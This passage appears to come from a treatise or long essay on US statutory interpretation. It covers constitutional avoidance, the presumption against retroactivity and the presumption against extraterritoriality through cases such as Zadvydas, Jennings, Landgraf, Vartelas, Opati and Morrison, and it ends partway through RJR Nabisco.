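Justice Louis Brandeis gave the best-known statement of the practice in a separate opinion in *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936). Shareholders of an Alabama power company had challenged its contract with a federal electricity agency. The majority upheld the contract, but Brandeis wrote that the Court should not have reached the constitutional issue. He listed seven rules for avoiding such issues, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Constitutional Avoidance Doctrine* (2022) treats as the core of the doctrine. Most concern when a court should decline to decide a constitutional question. Under the seventh, a court that seriously doubts a statute's constitutionality should first look for a "fairly possible" reading that avoids the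 question.

The Court's test in *NLRB v. Catholic Bishop of Chicago* (1979) worked as a clear-statement rule, because general words that literally covered church schools were not enough. Federal labour law covers employers in general, with a list of exceptions that does not include church schools. When Catholic schools refused to bargain with unions representing their lay teachers, the labour board ordered them to do so. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for five justices, thought this might interfere with religious freedom, so he looked for a clearly expressed intention to cover church schools and found none. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the majority's reading was not fairly possible, because Congress had listed its exceptions and church schools were not among them.

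In *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Florida Gulf Coast Building & Construction Trades Council* (1988), the Court narrowed a statute in a more natural way. A union handed out leaflets at a Florida shopping centre, asking customers to stay away because a builder there paid low wages. Labour law forbade unions to "threaten, coerce, or restrain" businesses in some disputes, and the Court held that peaceful leaflets did none of these things. It said that courts must read statutes to avoid serious constitutional problems unless that reading is plainly contrary to what Congress intended. It also quoted *Hooper*, although nobody had established that a ban on the leaflets would be unconstitutional.

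### Zadvydas and the missing time limit

After the immigration authorities obtain a final order to remove a noncitizen, they have a 90-day "removal period" to carry it out, and they normally detain the person during that time. Under the statute, certain people "may be detained beyond the removal period", but no maximum is set. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the Court had to decide how long the authorities could detain someone whom no other country would take.

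Kestutis Zadvydas was born in a displaced persons camp in Germany in 1948 and had lived in the United States since he was eight. He had a long criminal record, and his deportation order became final in 1994, after a cocaine conviction. Germany and Lithuania refused to take him because he was not their citizen, and an attempt to send him to the Dominican Republic, his wife's country, also failed. The Court heard his case with that of Kim Ho Ma, who had arrived as a child refugee from Cambodia and served two years in prison for manslaughter. Cambodia had no agreement with the United States to take people back.

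Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for five justices, began with the constitutional rule that the government may not deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law. Detention outside the criminal system needs a special justification, and the government offered two, preventing flight and protecting the public. Breyer thought the first was a weak reason to hold people who probably could not be removed. The Court had accepted the second as a reason for preventive detention only for narrow groups of especially dangerous people and with strong safeguards, but this provision reached even people who had broken the terms of a tourist visa.

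Breyer then looked for a clear indication that Congress wanted to allow indefinite detention. In his view, the word "may" gave officials discretion, but not necessarily unlimited discretion. Congress had been much more explicit in a separate provision that let the government keep holding terrorists if no country would accept them. He found nothing decisive in the legislative history either. He concluded that the government could detain people only for as long as was reasonably necessary to remove them, and that six months was presumptively reasonable. After that, if a detainee showed good reason to think removal was unlikely in the reasonably foreseeable future, the government would have to rebut that showing or release the detainee under supervision.

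Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted in dissent that very long detention could raise a substantial constitutional question. But he objected that the canon only lets a court choose between plausible readings, and he did not think the majority's reading was plausible. Congress had put "reasonable time" limits in neighbouring provisions but not in this one. It had also listed danger to the community as a ground for detention, and a person does not become less dangerous because a foreign government refuses to take him. Kennedy feared that the majority's reading would favour people who had committed the worst crimes, since other countries may be least willing to accept them. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Thomas, went further and denied that someone under a valid removal order has any constitutional right to be released into the country.

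Kennedy seems to have had the better argument about the text. "May" can leave open how much discretion officials have, but nothing in it suggests six months or a test based on diplomacy. Breyer supported the six-month figure with evidence that Congress had once doubted whether longer detention was constitutional, but Kennedy traced that evidence to a 1952 Senate report on a different law. Breyer's best point was that the provision on terrorists shows Congress knew how to deal explicitly with people whom no country would accept. That is a good reason to require equally explicit text before allowing lifelong detention. *Zadvydas* comes close to applying such a clear-statement rule, though not a strict one, because Breyer also looked for Congress's intention in the history of the law.

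### One reading for everyone

Breyer had written that noncitizens who had never been admitted to the country "would present a very different question". The Constitution gives such people less protection. In a 1953 case, the Court had allowed the government to hold a man on Ellis Island indefinitely, treating him as though officials had stopped him at the border.

*Zadvydas* had left open whether its time limit on detention applied to people who had never been formally admitted to the country, and *Clark v. Martinez* raised that question. Sergio Suarez Martinez and Daniel Benitez had come from Cuba in the 1980 Mariel boatlift. The government let them in without formally admitting them, and both later committed serious crimes. It could not send them back to Cuba and was no longer negotiating to do so. Scalia, who had dissented in *Zadvydas*, wrote for seven justices that the limit applied to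 them too.

In Clark v. Martinez, Justice Scalia relied on the statute's text, which applies the same words to people the government has admitted and people it has not. If those words limit how long the government can detain the first group, they set the same limit for the second, even if the Constitution would allow the second group to be detained indefinitely. "The lowest common denominator, as it were, must govern," he wrote. Otherwise the statute would be a "chameleon", changing its meaning from one litigant to the next. He also denied that Martinez was asserting someone else's constitutional rights. The Court had used the canon to interpret the statute, and Martinez was claiming his own statutory rights.

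Thomas thought this gave too much weight to a constitutional problem that might not exist in the case at hand. A litigant normally cannot have a law struck down because it would be invalid if applied to someone else, yet the Court in Martinez had narrowed the statute on that basis. Congress had also provided that if some applications of the law were unconstitutional, the rest should stand, which Thomas took as a sign that courts should look for constitutional doubts one application at a time.

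Thomas cited two awkward precedents about a law that pauses the time limit for bringing certain claims. In 2002 the Court held that the law did not cover claims against states, because Congress had not made this unmistakably clear. A year later it held that the same words did cover claims against counties, which lack the states' immunity. Scalia answered that the law had one fixed meaning and had never included the states. This answer is correct but incomplete, because the Court left states out over a constitutional concern that did not apply to counties. The government wanted the Court to draw a similar distinction between Zadvydas and Martinez.

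Scalia's approach makes statutes more predictable and pushes judges to be careful, because they cannot adopt a generous reading for a sympathetic plaintiff and withdraw it later. But it also makes a mistaken constitutional doubt more harmful. According to Thomas, lower courts had already used similar reasoning to extend a 2001 decision. That decision let noncitizens with criminal records challenge their removal through habeas corpus, a procedure for contesting detention, because they might otherwise have had no access to a court. The lower courts then gave the same right to noncitizens without criminal records, who could already appeal.

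### Jennings and the words "shall be detained"

Thirteen years after *Clark*, the Court declined to find a similar time limit in three related provisions, which apply while the government is still deciding whether to remove someone. Alejandro Rodriguez, a lawful permanent resident from Mexico, was the lead plaintiff in a class action. He had been detained for about three years without a hearing on whether to release him on bond. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on constitutional avoidance to require a bond hearing every six months, at which the government had to justify further detention by clear and convincing evidence.

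The table compares the provisions in the two cases.

| Whom the provision covers | Words on detention | Words on release | What the Court held |
|---|---|---|---|
| People already under a removal order (*Zadvydas*) | "may be detained beyond the removal period" | Supervision "if released" | Detention only while reasonably necessary for removal |
| People seeking admission (*Jennings*) | "shall be detained" | Temporary parole for urgent humanitarian reasons or significant public benefit | No right to periodic bond hearings |
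| People with certain criminal or terrorist histories (*Jennings*) | The government "shall take into custody" | "only if" needed for witness protection | No right to periodic bond hearings |
| Others awaiting a decision on removal (*Jennings*) | The government "may" arrest and detain | The government "may" release on bond | No right to further hearings every six months |

The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that none of the three provisions in *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018) expressly requires a bond hearing. Neither does the provision in *Zadvydas*, so Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority in *Jennings*, had to explain why silence allowed a time limit in *Zadvydas* but not in *Jennings*. He wrote that the avoidance canon applies only after ordinary textual analysis has produced more than one plausible reading. He added that a court using the canon must still "interpret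 the statute, not rewrite it", and he thought the Ninth Circuit had rewritten it.

Alito called *Zadvydas* a notably generous use of the canon and distinguished it on the text. The provision in *Zadvydas* used "may", which leaves some room for an implied limit, while the provisions on people seeking admission and on people with criminal histories used "shall", which does not. Those provisions also list when the government may release someone, which implies that it may not do so otherwise. They authorize detention only until removal proceedings finish, whereas the provision in *Zadvydas* set no end point. He complained that the detainees had not analyzed the wording of the provisions on people seeking admission. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court holds detained immigrants have no right to periodic bond hearings* (2018), he wrote that nothing in the text "even hints" at a six-month limit.

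Breyer dissented with Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, and read parts of his opinion aloud from the bench, as SCOTUSblog reported. He thought the majority's reading probably made the statute unconstitutional. He tried to meet Alito's demand for a textual alternative by arguing that a person on bail is still in a kind of legal custody, so a statute can require detention and still allow bail. This reading of "detained" is ingenious, but it fits poorly with provisions that treat release as the exception to custody.

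Alito's distinction works well for the two mandatory provisions. It is less obvious for the last provision in the table, which uses "may", as the provision in *Zadvydas* does. But people held under it could already ask for bond at the start of their detention, and the Ninth Circuit had added repeated hearings and a demanding standard of proof. Sotomayor joined Alito on this point but dissented on the others, according to Willamette Law Online's *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018).

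The order of argument had also changed. In *Zadvydas*, Breyer wrote at length about the Constitution before he examined the word "may", while in *Jennings* Alito began with the text. Because Alito found no ambiguity, he did not decide whether the Constitution itself required hearings and sent the case back for the lower court to consider that question. The justices in *Bond* were also divided over whether a constitutional concern can help to create an ambiguity.

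### Whether avoidance is restrained

Judges have usually defended avoidance as modest. If a court misreads a statute, Congress can amend it, but a mistaken ruling on the Constitution is very hard to undo. The Congressional Research Service describes the doctrine as a way to reduce the tension that arises when unelected judges set aside laws. Scalia gave a second defence in *Clark*, that the canon carries out what Congress wants because Congress presumably does not intend a reading that raises serious constitutional doubts.

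Critics have long doubted both claims. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, argued in the 1960s that the case for saving a statute from certain invalidity does not extend to a statute whose validity is merely in doubt. A legislature would presumably rather have a narrow law than none, but if the court might well have upheld the broad law, there is no reason to assume the legislature would give it up to spare judges a hard question. Thomas made a related point in *Clark*, presuming that Congress wants its laws to reach as far as the Constitution allows. Neither his presumption nor Scalia's opposite one is true of every statute, but the clause about invalid applications gave Thomas better evidence than Scalia had.

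Avoidance also extends constitutional limits beyond what the Constitution requires. In 1983 Judge Richard Posner called the result a judge-made "penumbra" that prohibits much the same things as the Constitution itself. Catholic schools were exempted from the labour board's jurisdiction although the Court never held that the First Amendment protected them, and Martinez benefited from a limit that the Constitution may not have required. Adrian Vermeule's 1997 article *Saving Constructions* distinguished the classical and modern forms of avoidance and collected cases in which the Court narrowed a statute and later decided that the broader version would have been valid, so some of the narrowing had been unnecessary. Scalia cited these examples in *Clark* to show that avoidance does not decide constitutional questions.

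In *Ashwander Revisited* (1995), Frederick Schauer attacked the claim that avoidance is modest. A court that strains a statute's words to avoid a constitutional ruling still prevents the legislature from getting the law it enacted. Schauer saw no reason to regard this as a smaller intrusion than deciding the constitutional question. It may also be harder to see, because a court that strikes down a law has to explain which part of the Constitution the law violates and why.

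In *Active Avoidance* (2015), Neal Katyal and Thomas Schmidt added that the Court can use the canon to develop new constitutional law. Their leading example is a 2009 case about the Voting Rights Act, which made some states and localities obtain federal approval before changing their election rules. The Court avoided deciding whether this requirement was valid by interpreting an exemption broadly enough for a small Texas utility district to seek it. But it also criticised the law for treating states unequally, and four years later it relied on that criticism to strike down the formula for determining which places needed approval. Katyal and Schmidt argue that the first decision looked cautious but prepared the way for a major constitutional change, and that the Court introduced the new principle without having to defend it fully.

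Defenders of avoidance can also cite this example. In 2009 the Court warned Congress and gave it four years to revise the formula, which striking the formula down would not have done. Requiring clear text can similarly treat a constitutional value as a resistance norm, which makes a law harder to enact without forbidding it. Congress responded to *Zadvydas* less than four months later by expressly authorising renewable six-month periods of detention for some noncitizens who threatened national security or had been involved in terrorism, even if the government could not remove them soon.

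That reply came in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, when Congress was unusually willing to legislate on security. Even then, Congress did not restore the power to hold people like Zadvydas, who had ordinary criminal records. Congress also had four years to update the voting formula and never did. As Thomas observed, the realities of the legislative process often prevent Congress from re-enacting a meaning that a court has upset. The argument from dialogue is therefore strongest when a statute was unclear and Congress can realistically respond. It does little to justify replacing a clear provision and requiring Congress to enact it again.

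### Hansen and recent disputes over detention

The Court has become warier of invoking the canon openly, though it still reaches similar results. Krishnakumar (2019) calls this "passive avoidance" and cites *Bond* and *Elonis v. United States* (2015) as examples. In *Elonis*, the Court read a law against threats as requiring more than negligence, so it did not have to decide whether the First Amendment protected a man's violent Facebook posts.

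Justice Amy Coney Barrett openly used the avoidance canon in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had collected nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens for an "adult adoption" programme that he falsely claimed would lead to citizenship. A jury convicted him under a law against encouraging or inducing a noncitizen to live in the country illegally. He argued that the law was invalid because it would also punish a large amount of protected speech, such as advising an undocumented immigrant about social services. According to SCOTUSblog, the government conceded that the law would be unconstitutional if "encourage" and "induce" had their ordinary meaning.

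Barrett, writing for seven justices, held that these were technical terms from criminal law, covering only people who intentionally solicit or assist a specific illegal act. She thought this was the best reading, but added that the Court should adopt it even if it were only "fairly possible". Defendants usually ask courts to narrow criminal laws, but Hansen wanted the broadest possible reading so that the Court would strike down the whole provision. Barrett answered that a judge's task is to "seek harmony, not to manufacture conflict" between a law and the Constitution.

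Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with Sotomayor, suggested that the canon has less force in an overbreadth challenge. Her argument has some merit, because courts allow these challenges on the ground that people may read a broad law and stay silent, and Barrett's interpretation did not change the words that ordinary readers will see. But the interpretation does bind prosecutors and lower courts, and the government's concession made *Hansen* an easier case for avoidance than one based only on constitutional doubt.

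In the detention cases, the Court has kept *Zadvydas* but not extended it. The Third Circuit had read bond hearing requirements into the provision at issue in *Zadvydas*. In *Johnson v. Arteaga-Martinez* (2022), the Supreme Court said that these requirements went well beyond the limit in *Zadvydas* and that *Jennings* did not permit such a use of the canon. It again left the constitutional claims for later.

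A newer dispute concerns whom the mandatory detention provisions cover. In July 2025, the immigration authorities took the position that people who had entered the country without inspection, even many years earlier, were still applicants for admission whom the government had to detain without bond. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the decisions of immigration judges, agreed that September in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado*. Many federal district judges rejected this view, mainly because the provision refers to someone "seeking admission", which does not naturally describe a person who has lived in the country for a decade. The Fifth Circuit accepted the government's reading in February 2026.

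*Jennings* ruled out using constitutional avoidance to require periodic hearings, but it does not rule out the canon in this dispute. A judge who finds both readings of "seeking admission" plausible could choose between them without adding a deadline to the statute. The constitutional doubt would be substantial, since *Zadvydas* held that due process protects everyone inside the country, including people whose presence is unlawful. But a judge who thinks the text plainly favours the government could not use the canon and would have to decide whether the Constitution allows the detention.

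## Landgraf v. USI Film Products and new law applied to past conduct

A law that changes the consequences of past conduct can also raise constitutional doubts, but courts usually handle it with an older and more specific rule, the presumption against statutory retroactivity. Under this rule, a court does not apply a new statute to burden someone for past conduct unless Congress has clearly indicated that it should. The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994).

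Barbara Landgraf worked nights at a factory in Tyler, Texas, running a machine that made plastic bags. A co-worker, John Williams, repeatedly harassed her with remarks and physical contact. Her supervisor did not help, but the personnel manager investigated, reprimanded Williams and moved him to another department. Landgraf quit four days later. In 1989 she sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination.

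The trial judge found that Williams had sexually harassed Landgraf and caused her mental anguish, but that the harassment had not been severe enough to force her to resign. She lost because Title VII then offered back pay and similar relief to people who had lost a job or a promotion, but no damages for harassment itself. In November 1991, while her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act let victims of intentional discrimination recover compensatory and punitive damages, with a combined cap of $300,000 for the largest employers, and let either side demand a jury if the victim sought such damages.

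### What Congress said about timing

The 1991 Act provided that it "shall take effect upon enactment", which fixes when the Act becomes law but not which events it governs. Congress had been much clearer a year earlier, when it passed a bill whose damages provisions covered "all proceedings pending on or commenced after the date of enactment". The president vetoed that bill, partly because of its "unfair retroactivity rules", and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. The 1991 Act did not include the earlier bill's language about pending proceedings.

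Landgraf therefore had to argue by inference. The Act took effect at once "except as otherwise specifically provided", and two provisions made exceptions for the past. One exempted an old lawsuit against the Wards Cove Packing Company. The other excluded past conduct from the Act's new protections for Americans working abroad, which reversed the *Arabian American Oil* decision. Landgraf argued that the rest of the Act must therefore apply to pending cases. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, granted that the argument had some force, but he thought it would be surprising if Congress had settled such an important question through two minor provisions.

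The legislative history did not help Landgraf. One senator had said that the Act would not apply retroactively, and another that the courts would have to decide. Proposals to make the Act expressly prospective had failed. Justice Stevens concluded that members of Congress had agreed to leave their disagreement about retroactivity unresolved.

### Two precedents with opposite defaults

The courts then needed a default rule, and the Supreme Court had announced two. In *Bradley v. School Board of Richmond* (1974), parents had sued to desegregate the schools of Richmond, Virginia, and Congress passed a law on lawyers' fees while their case was on appeal. The Court applied the new law to their case. It said that a court should apply the law in force at the time of its decision unless this would cause manifest injustice or Congress had indicated otherwise.

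In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Court took the opposite approach. A federal department had used rules issued in 1984 to recover money it had already paid hospitals under Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. The Court held that the department had no authority to do this, and added that it would not read statutes or regulations as retroactive "unless their language requires this result".

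*Bradley* would give Landgraf the benefit of the new law unless her employer showed injustice, while *Bowen* would deny it to her without clear text. Both decisions were unanimous, and Stevens overruled neither. He observed that courts could already make a school board pay the other side's lawyers on general principles of fairness, and that the trial judge in *Bradley* had done so. The new law had therefore imposed no unforeseeable burden. This explanation reconciles the results of the two cases well enough, but it is less faithful to the wording of *Bradley*, which stated a general rule. Stevens had to explain that this wording did not displace the presumption against laws with truly retroactive effect.

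### The test and how it sorts new laws

The *Landgraf* test applies when Congress passes a statute after the events at issue in a lawsuit. The court first asks whether Congress has expressly prescribed the statute's temporal reach. If it has, the court follows that instruction unless doing so would violate the Constitution.

If Congress has given no such instruction, the court asks whether applying the statute would have a retroactive effect. Applying it would have that effect if it impaired rights a party held when he acted, increased his liability for past conduct, or attached new duties to completed transactions. The statute can govern the pending case if it would do none of these things, but otherwise it cannot unless Congress clearly intended the retroactive effect.

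A law is not retroactive merely because it upsets someone's plans. A new ban on gambling hurts a person who is already building a casino, but it regulates only gambling that happens after it takes effect.

The table shows how the test applies to several kinds of new law in a pending case about earlier conduct when Congress has said nothing about timing.

| New law | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
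| Punitive damages | No | It punishes the defendant for past conduct |
| Compensatory damages | No | It increases what the defendant owes for past conduct |
| Right to a jury | Yes, if the trial is still to come | It changes how the court decides the case, not what anyone owes |
| Change in a court's jurisdiction | Usually | It normally changes only which court hears the claim |
| Change in the power to grant an injunction | Yes | An injunction governs future conduct |

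Landgraf would not have gained a new trial from the jury provision alone. A new right to a jury does not ordinarily undo a trial that a judge has already held, and the Act allowed a jury only when the plaintiff sought the new damages. In 1952, the Court had ordered the dismissal of a properly filed suit because Congress had since repealed the statute that gave the trial court jurisdiction. In 1921, it had held that a new labour law governed an injunction against picketing even though Congress passed the law after the suit began.

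Compensatory damages were the hardest item to classify. The Act did not prohibit anything that had been lawful before, and Stevens accepted that this weakened objections based on fairness. Justice Harry Blackmun, the only dissenter, thought those objections had no weight, because sexual harassment at work had been illegal for years and nobody has a vested right to do wrong.

Stevens answered that the company had acted promptly when Landgraf complained to the personnel manager, and that the law at the time imposed no liability on an employer that corrected harassment before it drove the victim out. This is a fair answer for her employer, but it would not justify protecting a company that had ignored her, and the presumption protects both. Stevens also gave a reason that applies to every defendant. Retroactive laws can be useful, for example to correct a mistake, but Congress itself should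 decide whether the benefit is worth the unfairness.

Even when Congress expressly applies a law to past conduct, judges can disagree about whom it covers. A 2018 law reduced certain prison terms for earlier offences if a sentence "has not been imposed" by the date of enactment. In *Hewitt v. United States* (2025), the Court had to decide whether this helped defendants who were sentenced before that date but had to be resentenced because courts had set aside their original sentences. It held, by five votes to four, that it did.

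### Scalia's alternative

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas, agreed that Landgraf should lose but disagreed with Stevens about what counts as a clear statement. He thought only the statute's text could supply one. Scalia complained that the majority had turned a clear-statement rule into a "discernible legislative intent" rule by examining what senators had said. Stevens's version is nearer to a demanding rebuttable presumption on the ladder of strength described earlier, although courts and lawyers commonly call it a clear-statement rule.

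Scalia also objected that the majority's definition of retroactivity, which was based on existing rights, could not explain the majority's own results. An order to pay the other side's lawyers costs a defendant money just as damages do, but the majority had approved applying the fee law in *Bradley*. A new rule of evidence is procedural, yet no court would use it to throw out testimony that a witness had already given.

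Justice Scalia proposed asking what activity the new rule regulates. Unless Congress clearly says otherwise, the rule covers only such activity that occurs after it takes effect. A damages provision regulates how employers treat their workers, so the relevant event in Landgraf was the harassment. The relevant event is the giving of testimony for a rule about expert evidence, the court's issuing of the order for a rule about injunctions, and the court's exercise of its power for a rule about jurisdiction.

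Scalia's approach explains the cases on injunctions and jurisdiction more neatly than the majority's does. But it depends heavily on purpose, which is slightly awkward for a textualist. A judge has to work out what a rule is for before deciding what it regulates, and Scalia admitted that this could be difficult. For example, if a law on lawyers' fees exists to encourage people to sue, the relevant event is the filing of the suit, but if it exists to help them carry the suit through, the relevant event is the end of the case.

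### Guilty pleas and a trip to Greece

The two methods can lead to different outcomes, as they did in the Supreme Court's *Vartelas v. Holder* (2012). Both that case and *INS v. St. Cyr* (2001) concerned a 1996 immigration law that made the consequences of old convictions much harsher for noncitizens.

St. Cyr, a lawful permanent resident, had pleaded guilty to a crime that made him deportable. At the time, he could have asked the government to let him stay. The 1996 law abolished that form of relief, and the government then began proceedings to remove him. The Court held that the new law did not apply to him. People in his position had almost certainly considered the chance of relief when they gave up their right to a trial, and Congress had not clearly taken that chance from them. The holding did not depend on whether he would have received the relief, which was discretionary.

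Congress could have prevented the dispute with wording like that used elsewhere in the 1996 law, where it applied a new definition to convictions entered "before, on, or after" the date of enactment.

Panagis Vartelas, a Greek immigrant, had lived in the United States for decades. In the early 1990s, one of his partners in a Queens auto body shop used the shop's photocopier to make counterfeit travellers' cheques. Vartelas helped perforate the sheets but received no money. He pleaded guilty in 1994 and served four months. Under the law at the time, a permanent resident with such a conviction could make short trips abroad and return freely, and Vartelas regularly visited his parents. The 1996 law treated people with his kind of conviction as new applicants for admission whenever they came back. In 2003 an officer applied it to him when he returned from a week in Greece, and an immigration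 judge ordered him removed.

The Court ruled for Vartelas in an opinion by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, by six votes to three according to SCOTUSblog's *Vartelas v. Holder*. The government argued that the relevant event was his return in 2003, long after the law took effect. Ginsburg called this argument disingenuous, since the law burdened his innocent trip only because of the old crime. She distinguished this law from bans on felons owning guns, which address a present danger, and from longer sentences for repeat offenders, which punish the latest crime.

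The court of appeals had ruled against Vartelas because he could hardly have relied on immigration law when he committed forgery. Ginsburg replied that a party doesn't have to prove reliance. The presumption concerns what Congress intended, so it should not depend on one litigant's state of mind. She added that Vartelas had probably relied on the old law when he pleaded guilty, which strengthened his case.

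Scalia dissented. His method favored the government because he read the statute as regulating entry into the country. UC Davis School of Law's *Opinion analysis* reports that he saw the provision as guarding against future dangers from noncitizens prone to crime. That purpose is plausible, but it is odd for such a law to depend on travel, because the same man would have posed the same danger if he had stayed in Queens. The Supreme Court's transcript shows that Scalia had protested at oral argument that both sides built their cases on *Landgraf* and neglected *Republic of Austria v. Altmann* (2004).

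### Foreign states and the embassy bombings

In *Altmann*, the Court declined to apply the presumption against retroactivity to the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. Maria Altmann sued Austria to recover six Gustav Klimt paintings that had belonged to her uncle, a refugee from the Nazis. The taking long predated the Act, and Austria argued that American courts would have granted it immunity at the time.

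*Landgraf* did not clearly resolve this. The Act concerned jurisdiction, which normally favours applying the new law, but it could also expose Austria to a suit it would not previously have faced. The Court allowed the suit to proceed, reasoning that foreign immunity is mainly a courtesy reflecting current relations between countries, not a right that foreign states rely on when planning their conduct. It also relied on the Act's statement that courts should "henceforth" decide claims to immunity. Ropes & Gray's *Justices Seem Poised To Increase Cos Liability Overseas* (2020) links the decision to the courts' habit of deferring to Congress and the president on foreign policy.

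*Opati v. Republic of Sudan* (2020) arose from al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Victims and their relatives accused Sudan of supporting the bombers. In 2008 Congress amended the 1976 Act to create a federal claim against state sponsors of terrorism, with damages that "may include" punitive damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Permits Retroactive Punitive Damages Against Sudan in Terrorism Cases* (2020) explains that Congress also let plaintiffs convert old cases to the new claim and file related ones. The trial court awarded about $4.3 billion in punitive damages, but the court of appeals set that award aside.

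Sudan conceded that the new claim covered past attacks, but argued that Congress had not said clearly enough that punitive damages were available for them. All eight justices who took part rejected this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch did not decide whether *Altmann* had removed the presumption, because he thought the text satisfied it anyway. According to *Unanimous ruling for plaintiffs on punitive damages for embassy bombings* (Howe, 2020), he reasoned that Congress had authorised punitive damages under a new claim and had explicitly made that claim available for past acts of terrorism. He saw no reason to exclude punitive damages when the claim was applied to those acts. The word "may" only gave the trial judge discretion. Gorsuch later reasoned similarly in *Kirtz*, where he read a right to sue together with a definition of who could be sued.

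Sudan argued in the alternative that Congress should have to make a "super-clear statement" to authorise retroactive punishment, because such punishment is so constitutionally suspect. It could point to *Landgraf*, where Stevens had said that retroactive punitive damages would raise a serious constitutional question, which the Court would consider only if a statute explicitly authorised them. Gorsuch accepted that the question was serious, but said that a litigant who thinks a clear statute is unconstitutional should challenge it directly, which Sudan had not done. He also objected that Sudan could not say how much clearer than clear a statute would have to be, so courts and Congress could hardly plan around its proposed standard.

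That seems right, and it matches the Court's approach in *Jennings*, where a constitutional doubt could not displace text the majority considered clear. But the practical complaint also applies, to some extent, to the ordinary rule. *Case of the Day*, a post on the international litigation blog Letters Blogatory, points out that three appeals judges of differing outlooks had found no clear statement where eight justices found an obvious one. The justices left the court of appeals to decide whether relatives who were foreign nationals, and who had to sue under state law, could also recover punitive damages.

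## Morrison, RJR Nabisco and US law applied abroad

Nobody in *Opati* doubted that Congress meant its terrorism law to cover attacks in other countries, but most federal statutes prohibit conduct without specifying where. Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, a court does not apply such a statute to events outside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated that it should. Congress has the power to regulate conduct abroad, so the only dispute in these cases is whether it has used that power.

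The presumption took its modern form in *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991). Ali Boureslan, a naturalised American born in Lebanon, joined an oil company's Houston subsidiary as a cost engineer in 1979. A year later he moved, at his own request, to the parent company in Saudi Arabia, which dismissed him in 1984. He sued under Title VII, alleging discrimination because of his race, religion and national origin.

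Boureslan's best argument relied on Title VII's exemption for "the employment of aliens outside any State". He argued that Congress would not have needed this exemption if the Act never applied abroad, so it must have expected the Act to protect Americans there. He also pointed out that the Act defines commerce to include trade between a state "and any place outside thereof".

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a six-to-three majority, dismissed the definition of commerce as boilerplate. The Court had refused to apply other laws abroad even when they expressly mentioned foreign commerce. He thought the inference from the exemption would extend the Act too far. The Act does not distinguish American employers from foreign ones, so a French company in France would have to follow American discrimination law whenever it employed an American. He also noted that Congress had dealt with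 conflicts between American and foreign law when it extended the age discrimination law to workplaces abroad, but not in Title VII. Rehnquist recounted, without endorsing, the company's suggestion that the exemption concerned American possessions and leased military bases.

Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in dissent that the presumption also applies to possessions, so the company's explanation assumed that Congress expected the Act to reach beyond the country. Two years earlier, the Court had held that a similar inference from an exemption was clear enough to abrogate the states' immunity, even though the test for abrogation was supposed to be stricter.

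Marshall also quoted Justice Antonin Scalia, who as an assistant attorney general in 1975 had told Congress that the exemption implied that Title VII covered American citizens working anywhere in the world. In 1991 Scalia voted against Boureslan because the presumption required a clearly expressed intention and "mere implications" were not enough. The two positions are consistent, and they show how much the presumption can matter, since Scalia could accept the exemption as evidence of what the Act meant and still find it insufficient. Congress reversed the decision later that year in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

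### Deception in Florida, shares bought in Australia

*Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) involved events in two countries, whereas Boureslan had worked and been dismissed in Saudi Arabia. The bank had bought HomeSide Lending, a Florida company that managed mortgages for a fee. Investors alleged that HomeSide had manipulated its financial models to overstate the value of this business, and that the bank had repeated the inflated figures in its public accounts. In 2001 the bank announced large write-downs and its share price fell. The remaining plaintiffs were Australians who had bought their shares on foreign exchanges. They sued under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which forbids deception in connection with the purchase or sale of securities.

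For about four decades, lower courts had decided such cases with the conduct-and-effects test. They asked whether enough of the fraud had occurred in the United States, or whether it had substantially affected American markets or investors. The answer often depended on whether a judge considered the American part of a scheme central or merely preparatory. According to the American Society of International Law's *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd.*, the court of appeals weighed the events in each country and concluded that the heart of the alleged conspiracy was in Australia.

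The Supreme Court agreed unanimously that the investors should lose, but Scalia's majority opinion rejected the test, objecting that it had no basis in the text of section 10(b) and produced inconsistent results. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* quotes him calling it "judicial-speculation-made-law", since judges were guessing what Congress would have wanted if it had thought about the case. He replaced the test with a default rule that a statute does not apply abroad unless it clearly indicates that it does.

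The investors also argued that they were asking for a domestic application of the Act because the deception had begun in Florida. Scalia answered that few disputes lack all contact with the United States, and that the presumption would be a "craven watchdog" if any domestic activity were enough to defeat it. He looked to the "focus" of the Act and concluded that it was the purchase and sale of securities, not the place where the deception originated. Section 10(b) therefore covered only transactions in securities listed on American exchanges and purchases or sales of other securities in the United States, which excluded the Australians' purchases.

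This rule is easier to apply than the old test, but Justice John Paul Stevens, who concurred only in the judgment, described an investor it would fail to protect. In his example, company executives knock on doors in Manhattan and trick a retiree into putting her savings into shares listed only overseas. She could not sue under section 10(b) under the majority's rule, though the old test would almost certainly have protected her. Within weeks, Congress authorised the federal government, but not private investors, to bring some cases over foreign transactions.

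*Two New Supreme Court Decisions on the Presumption Against Extraterritoriality*, a post on Transnational Litigation Blog, compares the presumption with the Court's reluctance to let people sue under statutes that do not expressly allow it. In both areas, judges once used multifactor tests to fill gaps Congress had left, and the Court now expects Congress to fill them itself.

### Two answers under one racketeering law

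In *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016), the Court turned Scalia's reasoning into a general two-step test. A court first asks whether the provision gives a clear, affirmative indication that it applies abroad. If it does, the court applies it to foreign events as far as Congress has provided, without considering the provision's focus.

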